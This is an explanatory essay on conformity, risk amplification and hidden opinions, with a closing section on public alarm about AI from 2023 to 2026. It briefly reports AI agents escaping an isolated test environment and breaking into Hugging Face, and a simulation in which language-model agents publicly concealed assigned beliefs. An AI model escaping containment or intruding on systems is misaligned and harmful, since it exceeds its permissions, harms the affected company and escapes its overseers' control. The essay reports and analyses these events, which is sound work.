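FORRT's teaching text *Conformity* draws the usual lesson that a single ally can be enough to weaken the majority's pressure. In another experiment, Asch had an ally answer correctly for six rounds and then join the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 students never gave in to the majority. After the ally switched, the students gave in about as often as those who had faced a united majority throughout. Their errors rose less if the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. This suggests that a sceptical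 official who publicly recants may discourage other sceptics more than one who resigns and says nothing.

Asch's interviews suggest that only some of the conformity he measured was pretence. Of those who gave in, some quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, which is an informational reason for conforming. Others thought their disagreement revealed some defect in themselves and tried desperately to hide it. Many suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, which would make the majority's agreement weak evidence, but went along anyway.

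A few of the independent students came to believe that the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw, because they thought that was their duty. When people in later experiments could answer anonymously, errors fell but did not disappear, so some of the yielding was probably sincere.

Textbooks tend to make conformity look stronger than it was. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 mentioned the 75 percent of students who gave in to the majority at least once, but none mentioned the 95 percent who defied it at least once.

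Asch's basic result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated his experiment with 210 people and found wrong answers in 33 percent of rounds. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 25 percent. When they used political statements instead, people conformed 38 percent of the time. Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 studies that used Asch's method and concluded that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

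### Warnings passed from person to person

Asch's majority repeated fixed answers, but in ordinary life people also change a message as they pass it on. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) gave a general account of this in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. In their framework, an event such as an accident produces signals that people and organisations pick up, interpret and pass on. Each acts as an "amplification station" that can strengthen or weaken the signal. As *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* summarises it, each station filters and decodes the signals, draws inferences and compares them with other messages. The resulting behaviour can have secondary effects, such as higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions, that go far beyond the original harm.

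The framework covers more than availability cascades. For example, a newspaper that exaggerates a spill amplifies the risk even if its readers never speak to one another. The framework is also hard to test as a whole because it allows for strengthening and weakening at every step.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tested one part of an availability cascade, the passing of a message from person to person. They gave the first person in each of 15 chains six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

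Most of the information disappeared as it passed along the chains. In one chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second person and 3 reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven more, and two of these survived. The messages in different chains also became less alike. At the start, about half of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's, and by the tenth person 87 percent was. One chain had come to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

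Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data imply that by the tenth person about 24 percent of the alarming statements remained, but only 11 percent of the reassuring ones. If a chain had begun with equal numbers of each, more than two-thirds of the remaining statements would have been alarming. People sometimes added alarming statements, but on average they said less and less about the dangers, and the message grew more frightening because they forgot the reassurance sooner.

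People also changed the message to fit their own views. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassurance. The correlation was only 0.25, however, so perceived danger explained about 6 percent of the variation in how people altered the message.

The evidence that worry itself grew along the chains is much weaker. Moussaïd and colleagues measured worry on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared it with the share of alarming statements in the message each person heard. They estimated that people moved about 45 percent of the way from their starting worry towards the message. For example, a person who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent alarming ends at 0.58. They then used this rule in a computer simulation of much longer chains, in which even a neutral message usually became strongly alarming or strongly reassuring.

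However, the line they fitted to the real participants also contains a constant, which the simulation leaves out. It makes everyone's final worry 0.14 lower than the rule implies, so the same person would end at 0.44, and someone's worry would rise only if the share of alarming statements exceeded their starting worry by more than about 0.31. The constant may be an artefact of the questionnaires. Nobody knew enough about triclosan to rate it beforehand, so the first questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, which people may fear more. Either way, the striking polarisation occurred in the simulation, while worry among the real participants varied a great deal from person to person.

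Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, used written messages to test whether accurate information could correct the drift. They recruited 154 people, mostly students, for 14 chains, half discussing nuclear energy and half food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One branch continued as before, while in the other the sixth person read the original articles as well as the latest message.

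Reading the articles reduced factual distortion but did not clearly make the messages less negative. The sixth person distorted 61 percent of statements without the articles and 20 percent with them. But in the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was much more negative than the first person's, whether or not the sixth person had read the articles. The difference in tone between the two branches was not statistically significant. With only seven messages in each branch, a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected, so this result is weak evidence that balanced information is useless.

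Jagiello and Hills also concluded that negativity grows faster for a dreaded subject such as nuclear power. Messages about nuclear power were more negative overall than those about additives, at 74 percent against 65 percent. The rise in negativity along the chain was statistically clear for nuclear power and not for additives, but a direct comparison of the two patterns showed no sign of a difference. Participants' own sense of danger rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, about the same for both subjects.

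People who said they knew more about a subject changed their minds less and passed on messages that were less negative. Kuran and Sunstein's theory would predict this, but Jagiello and Hills did not assign how much each person knew, so these people may also have differed from the others in other ways.

A balanced set of statements is also not necessarily an accurate account of a risk. Neither experiment had a correct answer, so neither can show that people ended up too worried. The more worried participants may have had good reason for concern. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration banned triclosan from consumer soaps because manufacturers had not shown that it was safe for long-term daily use or worked better than plain soap.

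Experiments using games in which danger could actually strike produced the opposite pattern. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players linked in a network could tell their neighbours that they were safe or in danger. "Safe" signals spread significantly faster than "danger" signals, and whether a signal was true made no meaningful difference to its speed, so false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* repeated the game over several rounds. When disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but less far in later rounds.

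So alarm does not always spread more easily than calm. People lose little by passing on a worry about a distant chemical, but in the game a warning went with a decision to evacuate. The players' early complacency resembles the mood in the years before the Love Canal emergency more than the panic that followed it.

### When a minority overturns a norm

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how many committed people it takes to change what everyone else does. They put 194 people into ten online groups. Pairs of players saw a photograph of a face and earned money if they typed the same name for it. Once each group had settled on a name, the experimenters introduced accomplices who always used a different one. Most of the other players switched when accomplices made up about a quarter or more of the group, but not when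 there were fewer.

This figure has become a popular rule of thumb for social change, but it doesn't justify that use. In the underlying model, it depends on how many past rounds people take into account. The players also had no reason to prefer one name to another and no hidden opinion to reveal, so they lost nothing by switching once enough others had.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) came closer to Kuran's theory in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. Their players began with a norm that suited them. The experimenters then gradually changed the payments so that a different norm would have benefited more and more players, but anyone who switched before the others paid a penalty for not conforming.

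In 96 percent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm. This partly answers the objection that some set of thresholds can fit any outcome, because the experimenters set the payments and could work out a prediction before the players moved. But the result only shows that the model works when the thresholds are known, and nobody knows them in a real town.

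Many groups kept following a norm that had come to harm them. This happened even when players could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups switched when measures helped everyone see the benefits of change. The first people to switch tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more, much as Kuran assumes that people differ in how much they dislike pretending.

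### Conformity among AI agents

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) reports a simulation that used AI language models in place of human participants. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 simulated people, called agents, discussed a policy such as a ban on petrol leaf blowers. The instructions gave 16 of them a private belief against the policy and 4 a belief in its favour. After two rounds, the simulation added a message expressing serious concerns and asking whether anyone else shared them.

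Across eight models, agents who privately opposed the policy failed to oppose it in public between 64 and 94 percent of the time. The dissenting message rarely changed this. YS counted a cascade when open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48 percent of scenarios with GPT-4o and in at most 26 percent with each of the other seven models, one of which never produced a cascade.

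A stronger message did not always work better. When the dissenter hinted that several others privately agreed, GPT-4o's cascade rate rose to 64 percent. When the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80 percent opposed the policy, the rate fell to 25 percent. If people behaved like this, publishing secret ballot results would be a poor way to get them to voice private dissent.

There is little reason to think they do. The agents held their beliefs only because a prompt assigned them, and nothing would happen to them if they spoke up. Their instructions also told them to fit in and described most of the group as supporters. Removing both instructions left conformity at 52 to 92 percent, which YS takes as proof that the conformity arose from the discussion. It could as easily reflect a tendency to talk agreeably that the models acquired in training.

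The scoring adds to the doubt because it defined conformity broadly. A program searched each statement for words such as "oppose" or "reasonable" and counted any statement with no clear leaning as conformity, so someone who asked a neutral question would have counted as hiding their dissent. In a check on one model, the program agreed with human judges 82 percent of the time and found less conformity than they did, so its mistakes probably did not inflate the headline rates, at least for that model.

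YS also argues that simulations make norms look more stable than they are among people, citing the fall of the Berlin Wall and similar upheavals. But those famous cases are little evidence of how often a lone dissenter changes nothing. Without a comparison group of people discussing the same leaf blowers, no one can tell whether the agents conform more than people would.

### What the experiments leave out

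None of these experiments combines ease of recall, copying and concern for reputation. Hung and Plott (2001) combined copying with concern for reputation in *Information Cascades*, which repeated the game with urns under different payments. In one version, players earned money for matching the majority, and they copied more. In another, everyone earned money if the majority was right, and players were more willing to reveal what their own ball suggested. However, the experiment used money in place of approval, and the coloured balls were not vivid or frightening.

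The chain experiments used real dangers, but each person heard about the subject from only one other person. Participants did not learn how many others were worried or hear the claim again from someone else, so these experiments did not test the repetition involved in an availability cascade. Moussaïd and colleagues collected private ratings and recorded conversations from the same people, but did not report whether anyone voiced more alarm than they felt. That comparison would be difficult because the ratings and conversations were scored on different scales.

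A fuller experiment would give many small groups the same report about an unfamiliar chemical. In some groups people would work alone, in others they would see an anonymous count of how many were worried, and in the rest they would speak under their own names. Some would hear the claim once and others repeatedly, and all would finish with a secret ballot. Comparing people who worked alone with those who saw the count would measure copying, and comparing what people said under their own names with how they voted would measure pressure. A cascade could be tested for by checking whether groups whose members heard each other's views ended further apart than groups whose members worked alone.

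Social pressure would be the hardest part to reproduce. An experimenter cannot threaten a volunteer's job or turn her neighbours against her, and strangers who will never meet again have little reason to fear one another's disapproval.

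## Surveys and field experiments that compare private with public opinion

Survey researchers can question people who could lose their jobs or their neighbours' goodwill by speaking openly, a risk that laboratory experimenters cannot reproduce. But people who hide an opinion from their neighbours may also hide it from an interviewer.

Researchers also have to be clear about what they are measuring. A man who is worried about a waste dump may wrongly think that most of his neighbours are calm. He may also avoid the subject, or tell people that he isn't worried. Writers on public opinion often treat evidence of one of these as evidence of the others. But people who misjudge their neighbours don't always hide their own views, and people can lie about their views even when they know what their neighbours think.

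### How researchers measure a hidden opinion

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so no single answer can be traced. Suppose researchers want to know how many people in a town privately think a dump is harmless. They randomly split residents into two halves. One half gets four statements on other subjects, such as whether the town needs a new school. The other half gets the same four plus "The dump is harmless". If the first half agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30 percent of residents think the dump is harmless. If only 15 percent say so when an interviewer asks them directly, an estimated 15 percent of residents hide that opinion.

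This protects people only if their totals are ambiguous. Anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals that he thinks the dump is harmless, so researchers choose the other statements so that few people would accept or reject them all. It also helps if the answers can't be checked. "I go to a sports match every week" protects people less than "I am a sports fan", because an official could find out whether someone goes to matches. Interviewers have also seen people count off the statements on their fingers.

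The list estimate above is much less precise than one from a direct question. With 1,000 people, a direct question has a margin of error of less than 3 points either way. The list estimate's margin would be about 13 points if answers to the other four statements vary about as much as coin tosses, so the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 19,000 people. Careless answers add another error, because people who pick a number without reading are likely to pick a higher one from a longer list.

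Another method is to ask some people anonymously and others in a setting where people they know may learn their answers. If researchers assign people to the two settings at random, the difference in answers measures the effect of that particular audience only. The difference will understate the effect if people do not trust the promise of anonymity.

To find out whether people misjudge each other's opinions, researchers ask them for their own opinion and for a guess at how many others share it. The main problem is that people who have no idea often say half. A resident who says that 50 percent of a town is worried appears to underestimate the worry if the true figure is 80 percent and to overestimate it if the figure is 20 percent.

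### Misjudging what other people think

The best-documented misjudgement of public opinion about a risk concerns climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 to estimate how many Americans were worried about climate change and how many supported four policies. They compared the estimates with national polls that the same survey company had conducted that year, using the same descriptions of the policies.

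| Opinion | Share in polls (percent) | Average guess (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66 | 43 |
| A carbon tax, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67 | 37 |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80 | 43 |
| All electricity from renewable sources by 2035 | 66 | 40 |
| A Green New Deal (a large programme of clean energy and jobs) | 66 | 38 |

Depending on the question, 79 to 88 percent of people guessed too low. Democrats, independents and Republicans all did so, and people were no better at judging their own state than the whole country.

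Many of the estimates were probably not carefully considered, since they clustered around 50 and 25 percent. But people who were merely guessing should have averaged about 50 percent, and these averages were all lower, so Americans do seem to expect more opposition than the polls find.

The polls may also overstate support for climate policy. People can tell a pollster that they support a carbon tax without having to pay it, and the description they were given mentioned a matching tax cut. When voters in Washington, a reliably Democratic state, voted by secret ballot on carbon charges in 2016 and 2018, only about 41 and 43 percent were in favour. Oil companies campaigned hard against the 2018 measure, and a specific law usually has more opponents than a general idea. Still, people who guess that about 40 percent of Americans support a carbon tax may be thinking of how their neighbours would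 vote, and their guess is a fairly good forecast of that.

Sparkman and colleagues also looked for signs of the availability heuristic, which should lead people who see more climate protests nearby to make smaller errors. The average error was slightly smaller in the states with the most protests, at about 26 points, than in those with the fewest, at 28. Very conservative people were wrong by 33 points and very liberal people by 22, which suggests that people partly assume that others think as they do, a tendency psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. All of these comparisons are correlations, so none of them shows what causes the errors.

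The gap also appears outside the United States. In 2021 and 2022 the Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll, asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries similar questions. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots would. The average guess was too low in every country, though in one the difference could have been due to chance.

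The income question has the same weakness as the American polls, because people were speaking to an interviewer and paid nothing. The researchers tested the question on a separate American sample and found that people who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity when they had real money to divide. The answers are therefore related to actual giving, but they do not show that 69 percent would pay every month. Some of the apparent pessimism about others may be a realistic expectation that fewer people would pay than say they would.

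People who thought that more of their compatriots would contribute were more willing to contribute themselves. For each extra percentage point in their guess, the chance that they would say yes was 0.46 points higher. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share of willing people by about 12 points. But the false consensus effect, in which generous people assume that others are generous too, would produce the same correlation.

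On nuclear power, errors in estimating public opinion seem to depend more on the guesser's own position. Van der Pligt, van der Linden and Ester (1982), in *Attitudes to Nuclear Energy*, found a false consensus effect, in which supporters and opponents each gave higher estimates of support for their own position than the other side did. People who overestimate support for their own side have little reason to feel outnumbered, so this error may make both sides more outspoken.

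### Keeping quiet

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann founded the Allensbach Institute, the polling organisation that Kuran hoped would help to measure revolutionary potential. In 1974 she published her theory of the *spiral of silence*, which holds that people fear isolation and constantly try to sense which opinions are gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered fall quiet, which makes their side look smaller than it is and leads more of its members to stop speaking. A "hard core" keeps talking regardless, much like the people in Kuran's model whose threshold is zero.

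The spiral of silence theory grew out of the West German election of 1965. The two main parties stayed level in the polls from December until September, while more and more people expected one of them to win. In the last days, 3 to 4 percent of voters moved to the expected winner. This is odd evidence for a theory about silence, because the ballot was secret. Those who switched may have taken other people's expectations as a sign of which party was better, or reacted independently to the same campaign news.

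Later researchers tested the prediction more directly by asking people whether they would discuss an issue with others and whether they thought most people agreed with them. Noelle-Neumann's version asked people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who held a particular view. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 such studies, with more than 27,000 participants in total. The average correlation between feeling that others agree and being willing to speak was 0.10. If half of people feel they are in the majority and half of all people are willing to speak, this correlation means that 55 percent of those who feel they are in the majority would speak, compared with 45 percent of the rest. An earlier meta-analysis by Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997) found a correlation about half as large.

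The effect was much larger than average when people imagined talking to family, friends or neighbours about an issue that affected them directly. The correlation was then 0.34, which corresponds to 67 percent against 33. Residents beside a waste dump are in this situation, and the result fits Kuran's view that approval matters most when it comes from people one depends on.

Even the larger correlation may not be due to fear of isolation, because people with strong opinions talk more and may also be more inclined to think that others agree with them. In an experiment reported in *Climate of Silence* (2016), Geiger and Swim told some students who were worried about climate change that many of their fellow students were worried too, and those students became more willing to discuss it. Misjudging others' views was therefore one cause of silence in this case. Students who thought they were outnumbered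 mainly expected to seem less competent in a conversation, and fear of being disliked did not explain their reluctance.

People may be reluctant to speak for reasons other than social pressure. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an experiment in 63 countries, found that belief in climate change averaged about 86 percent, but only 57 percent of participants were willing to share information about it on social media. Willingness to share was 18 percent in Latvia and 93 percent in Kenya. Some who were unwilling may have feared criticism, but others may never post about public affairs.

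### Saying what one does not believe

Braghieri's *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024) provides some of the clearest evidence of preference falsification. He compared the views on sensitive social and political subjects that American college students reported in private with those they reported when other students might see them. The public statements differed from the private ones and were less informative about what students privately thought. The audience corrected for this only in part, so Kuran and Sunstein seem to have been right, in this setting, to guess that listeners would allow too little for pretence.

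Students on a campus belong to an unusually small community, so the result is weak evidence of how much residents of a town misreport their fear of a chemical. List experiments on risk are more relevant. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2021), in *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism*, surveyed about 3,600 people each in Germany and the United States. They asked everyone directly about the causes of climate change, and later gave half of each sample a list that included the statement that humans do not cause it.

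In the United States, 15 percent denied any human role when asked directly, and the list experiment put the share at 23 percent. In Germany, 4 percent denied it when asked directly, and the list experiment put the share about three times as high. Such gaps would be knowledge falsification, with people understating their doubts about a danger. But the American difference of 7.7 points is uncertain and could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 15.4.

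There are two reasons to doubt even the middle of that range. First, people who deny climate change openly should, on average, agree with one more statement when the denial is on their list. In both countries the increase was significantly different from one, so something about the experiment did not work as intended. Second, the direct question also offered the answer that climate change has partly natural and partly human causes. Someone who thinks the human part is tiny might choose that answer and still agree with the blunt denial on the list, without hiding anything.

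The findings for particular groups passed this check more often. Among Americans in the top fifth of incomes, 12 percent openly denied a human role, while the list experiment implied that about 40 percent rejected one. In Germany the clearest gap was among voters for the main conservative parties. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suggest that German conservatives hide their doubts because every major party there accepts the science, whereas Republicans can speak freely. Yet their estimates for Republicans show a gap of 10 to 20 points, at least as large as the one for Democrats, which does not fit this explanation well.

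These results are also hard to reconcile with the finding that Americans underestimate concern about climate change. A sceptic who believes most Americans are unconcerned has little reason to hide his scepticism from them. Perhaps people care what particular audiences think, such as colleagues at a well-paid job or a university's survey team, but care little what the whole country thinks. If hidden scepticism had inflated the polls by 8 points, about 58 percent of Americans would really be worried, still well above the average guess of 43 percent.

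Other studies have looked for hidden opinions about a risk and found none. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many researchers suspected that people exaggerated how closely they followed the rules. Larsen, Nyrup and Petersen (2020) tested this with a list experiment in Denmark and found no sign that Danes under-reported their lapses.

### Falsification under an authoritarian government

Much stronger pressure should produce larger gaps between private and public opinion. Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, used a national social survey that happened to be under way in Shanghai on the evening of 25 September 2006, when national television announced that the city's Communist Party chief, Chen Liangyu, had lost his post and was under investigation for corruption. Interviewers questioned 119 people in the city before the announcement and another 281 afterwards.

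Chen was a popular local man, and the foreign press described his dismissal as the outcome of a struggle between factions. People in Shanghai who saw it that way would have had good reason to resent the dismissal and to hide their resentment from an interviewer. Jiang and Yang therefore compared direct questions about support for the state with questions that had no obviously correct answer, such as how happy people were and what they thought of the legal system.

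After the announcement, people in Shanghai expressed much more support for the state, but they were also much less happy and more cynical about the law. Jiang and Yang interpret this difference as preference falsification.

Another interpretation is that people believed the charges. Someone who learns that a leader he admired misused the city's social security fund might well become unhappy and lose faith in the law, while sincerely approving of the government that removed the leader. But that person should also conclude that official corruption is worse than he had thought, and people in Shanghai were reluctant to change their minds about that. This makes Jiang and Yang's interpretation more likely, though the "before" group had only 119 people.

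The gap was largest among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users, public employees and people who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution. Jiang and Yang had expected falsification to be most common among people who could find out what the official news left out and who had something to lose. But their study is not evidence of a cascade, because everyone in Shanghai heard the same announcement and each person could have decided alone to be careful with interviewers.

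List experiments in China have given different estimates of how much people hide their views. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 Chinese people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. When asked directly, about 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list experiment put support between 65 and 70 percent. More than 85 percent agreed when asked directly that China's system of government was the best, compared with just over half in the list experiment. An earlier list experiment in China, part of the World Values Survey, found no falsification, perhaps because its statements were easy to check. Another, on trust in government, found a gap of 5 to 14 percentage points between direct answers and the list estimate.

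*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the president's support in Russia was sincere. About 80 percent of people supported him in a list experiment, against 87 percent when asked directly. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled thirty years of list experiments and estimated that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points on average. Most people who say they support such a government therefore seem to mean it, but a 14-point gap could still matter a great deal if the hidden opponents have low thresholds for speaking out.

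The 2020 Chinese survey also differs from Jiang and Yang's on who hides discontent. They found the most falsification among the educated and the well off, but the 2020 list experiments showed more support for the Party among graduates than among people with little schooling. Jiang and Yang's survey came fourteen years earlier, after a sudden purge, so both findings may be correct for their time.

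### What happens when people learn the truth

If people act on mistaken ideas of what others think, correcting the mistake should change what they do. *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine* (Moehring, Collis and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this with 484,239 people in 23 countries during the pandemic. People underestimated how many of their compatriots would accept a vaccine. Those who learned the real figure became more willing to be vaccinated, mainly if they had been unsure. The same kind of information had mixed effects on willingness to wear a mask and no clear effect on willingness to keep a distance from others. The researchers measured only intentions and did not observe who was vaccinated.

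The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, on a subject unrelated to risk. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the men guessed how many others in their session agreed, with a prize for the best guess, about three-quarters guessed too low.

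A random half of the men then saw the true figure for their session. All of them could choose between a $5 gift card and signing up their wives for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32 percent of the informed men signed up their wives, compared with 23 percent of the uninformed men. The information raised the rate from 21 percent to about 33 percent among men who had underestimated the others' support, and made no difference among the rest.

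Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. Sixteen percent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. Six percent said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent of the others. There was no statistically clear increase in the number of wives working outside the home. The follow-up was missing 24 percent of the men and relied on husbands' own reports, which they may have adjusted to please the people who had told them about their neighbours' views.

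A second experiment avoided that problem. A Saudi survey company was recruiting about 300 women for a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping centres for 20 percent more pay. It told some of the women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of those women, 33 percent chose the shopping-centre job, compared with 18 percent of the others. According to the company's records, 26 percent turned up for it, compared with 15 percent of the others.

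Because the information was randomly assigned, these differences cannot have come from people reacting separately to the same news. The men's beliefs about their neighbours' opinions influenced their behaviour. This is one of the links a reputational cascade needs, and the case histories of American scares could not establish it.

Learning that nearly all his neighbours approve could make a man less afraid of disapproval, but it could also persuade him that the idea is better than he thought. Persuasion probably matters less here, since most of the men already approved, and the effect was no smaller when Bursztyn and colleagues excluded those who had at first said they disapproved.

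The Saudi men seem to have told the researchers what they really thought. In the larger national survey, 82 percent supported women working when asked directly, and a list experiment put the figure at 80 percent. The list experiment had only about 750 participants, so it could have missed a gap of several points. The men had mostly kept quiet about their views. Many said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. These men badly misjudged what other men thought, whereas those who discussed it often were nearly right.

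A man can agree that women should be allowed to work and still prefer his own wife to stay at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The students also largely underestimated support for women's work, but the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how such work affects the family. The misperception that Bursztyn and colleagues corrected may therefore be only one of several obstacles, which could help to explain why job applications rose more clearly than employment.

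Informed men still believed months later that more of their neighbours supported women's work, but nobody measured whether they passed this on, or whether a neighbour who saw one of their wives leave for work changed his own mind. A cascade would require the change to spread from informed men to others. Researchers could test for this by informing some men in certain neighbourhoods and none in others, then surveying the men in both who were not informed.

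## Public alarm about AI, 2023 to 2026

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss. Nobody can yet check how large it is, whereas researchers could eventually check how dangerous the chemicals at Love Canal and in apple juice were. There is more evidence on whether people became alarmed separately or because of one another, since pollsters have followed this alarm more closely than anyone followed the earlier scares.

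### The first wave and the lull after it

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months.

The polling company YouGov soon asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Its staff worried that asking about the pause beforehand had nudged people towards alarm, so YouGov ran a second poll without that introduction that also let people answer that such an outcome was impossible. The results were almost identical. In the second poll, 18 percent were very concerned, 28 percent were somewhat concerned, and 10 percent thought it impossible.

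YouGov has asked about this several times since. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 people that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result for the end of 2024. The later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (percent) |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 46 |
| November 2023 | 43 |
| November–December 2024 | 36 |
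| March 2025 | 37 |
| June 2025 | 43 |
| March–April 2026 | 45 |

Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents, so a difference of five points between two of them could be chance. The fall of ten points after spring 2023 and the later rise of nine are probably real. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar dip on a broader question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

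AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and the end of 2024, so the lull is hard to explain if concern simply follows the danger. The availability heuristic can explain it if extinction was in the news less. But millions of people can independently worry less as their memories fade, so the lull is not evidence that people were influencing each other.

Much of the concern also seems shallow. People who think extinction is very unlikely can still say they are concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible. In the spring 2026 poll, 63 percent were very concerned about fake video and audio, while 18 percent were very concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, between 9 and 16 percent included AI and between 53 and 65 percent included nuclear war.

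### A break-in and a resignation

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI had built the agents, and they had escaped from an isolated test environment. The following month OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, a pause it described in *Path to Astra* (2026).

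On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the risk from present models was low (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*).

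Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which describes an "online panic". In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the software blogger paddo gives a figure of 169 million by 13 September. He estimates that this was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, who resigned from a senior safety job at OpenAI in 2024, during the lull. View counts can include the same person many times, so they are a poor measure of how many people were worried, but repeat views are unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference.

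Several pollsters asked about AI within the next two weeks. Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September, summarised in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), found that 17 percent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

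The three polls asked different questions, so the apparent rise in concern from YouGov's 45 percent in the spring, by 18 points and then another 10, may partly reflect their wording. Someone who chose "moderate risk" in Politico's poll might tell YouGov that he is not very concerned, and a "potential threat" to survival is milder than the end of the human race.

### The case for a cascade

In 2023, critics of the campaigners described something like an availability cascade, usually calling it "AI panic" or "technopanic", meaning exaggerated public fear of a new technology. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt described how alarm spread from British tabloids to The New York Times and TIME. She argued that some of the people spreading it benefited from it. She said that warnings by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised the power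 of his products, and that campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky made a living from fear. Elon Musk's foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euros in funding in 2021. Kuran and Sunstein would call all of these people availability entrepreneurs.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, came even closer to the theory. He described a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" in which companies and commentators use frightening stories to win attention, and he placed AI at the end of a long list of predicted catastrophes that never happened, such as the famine forecast in 1964.

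Lewis's list is weak evidence because he left out alarms that proved justified. One of his examples is also doubtful. He mocks a forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions and says Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

Weiss-Blatt quotes the writer Michael Shermer, who told Yudkowsky that people were far more likely to die in a collision with a deer than because of AI. Kuran and Sunstein made a similar comparison between waste dumps and deer. Past deaths are a reasonable guide to a hazard that has existed for decades, but they provide very little evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

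The critics have interests as well. Weiss-Blatt wrote a book about the backlash against technology companies, and two of the people she quotes against the campaigners worked for Meta, which develops AI. Lewis's institute takes money from companies and governments.

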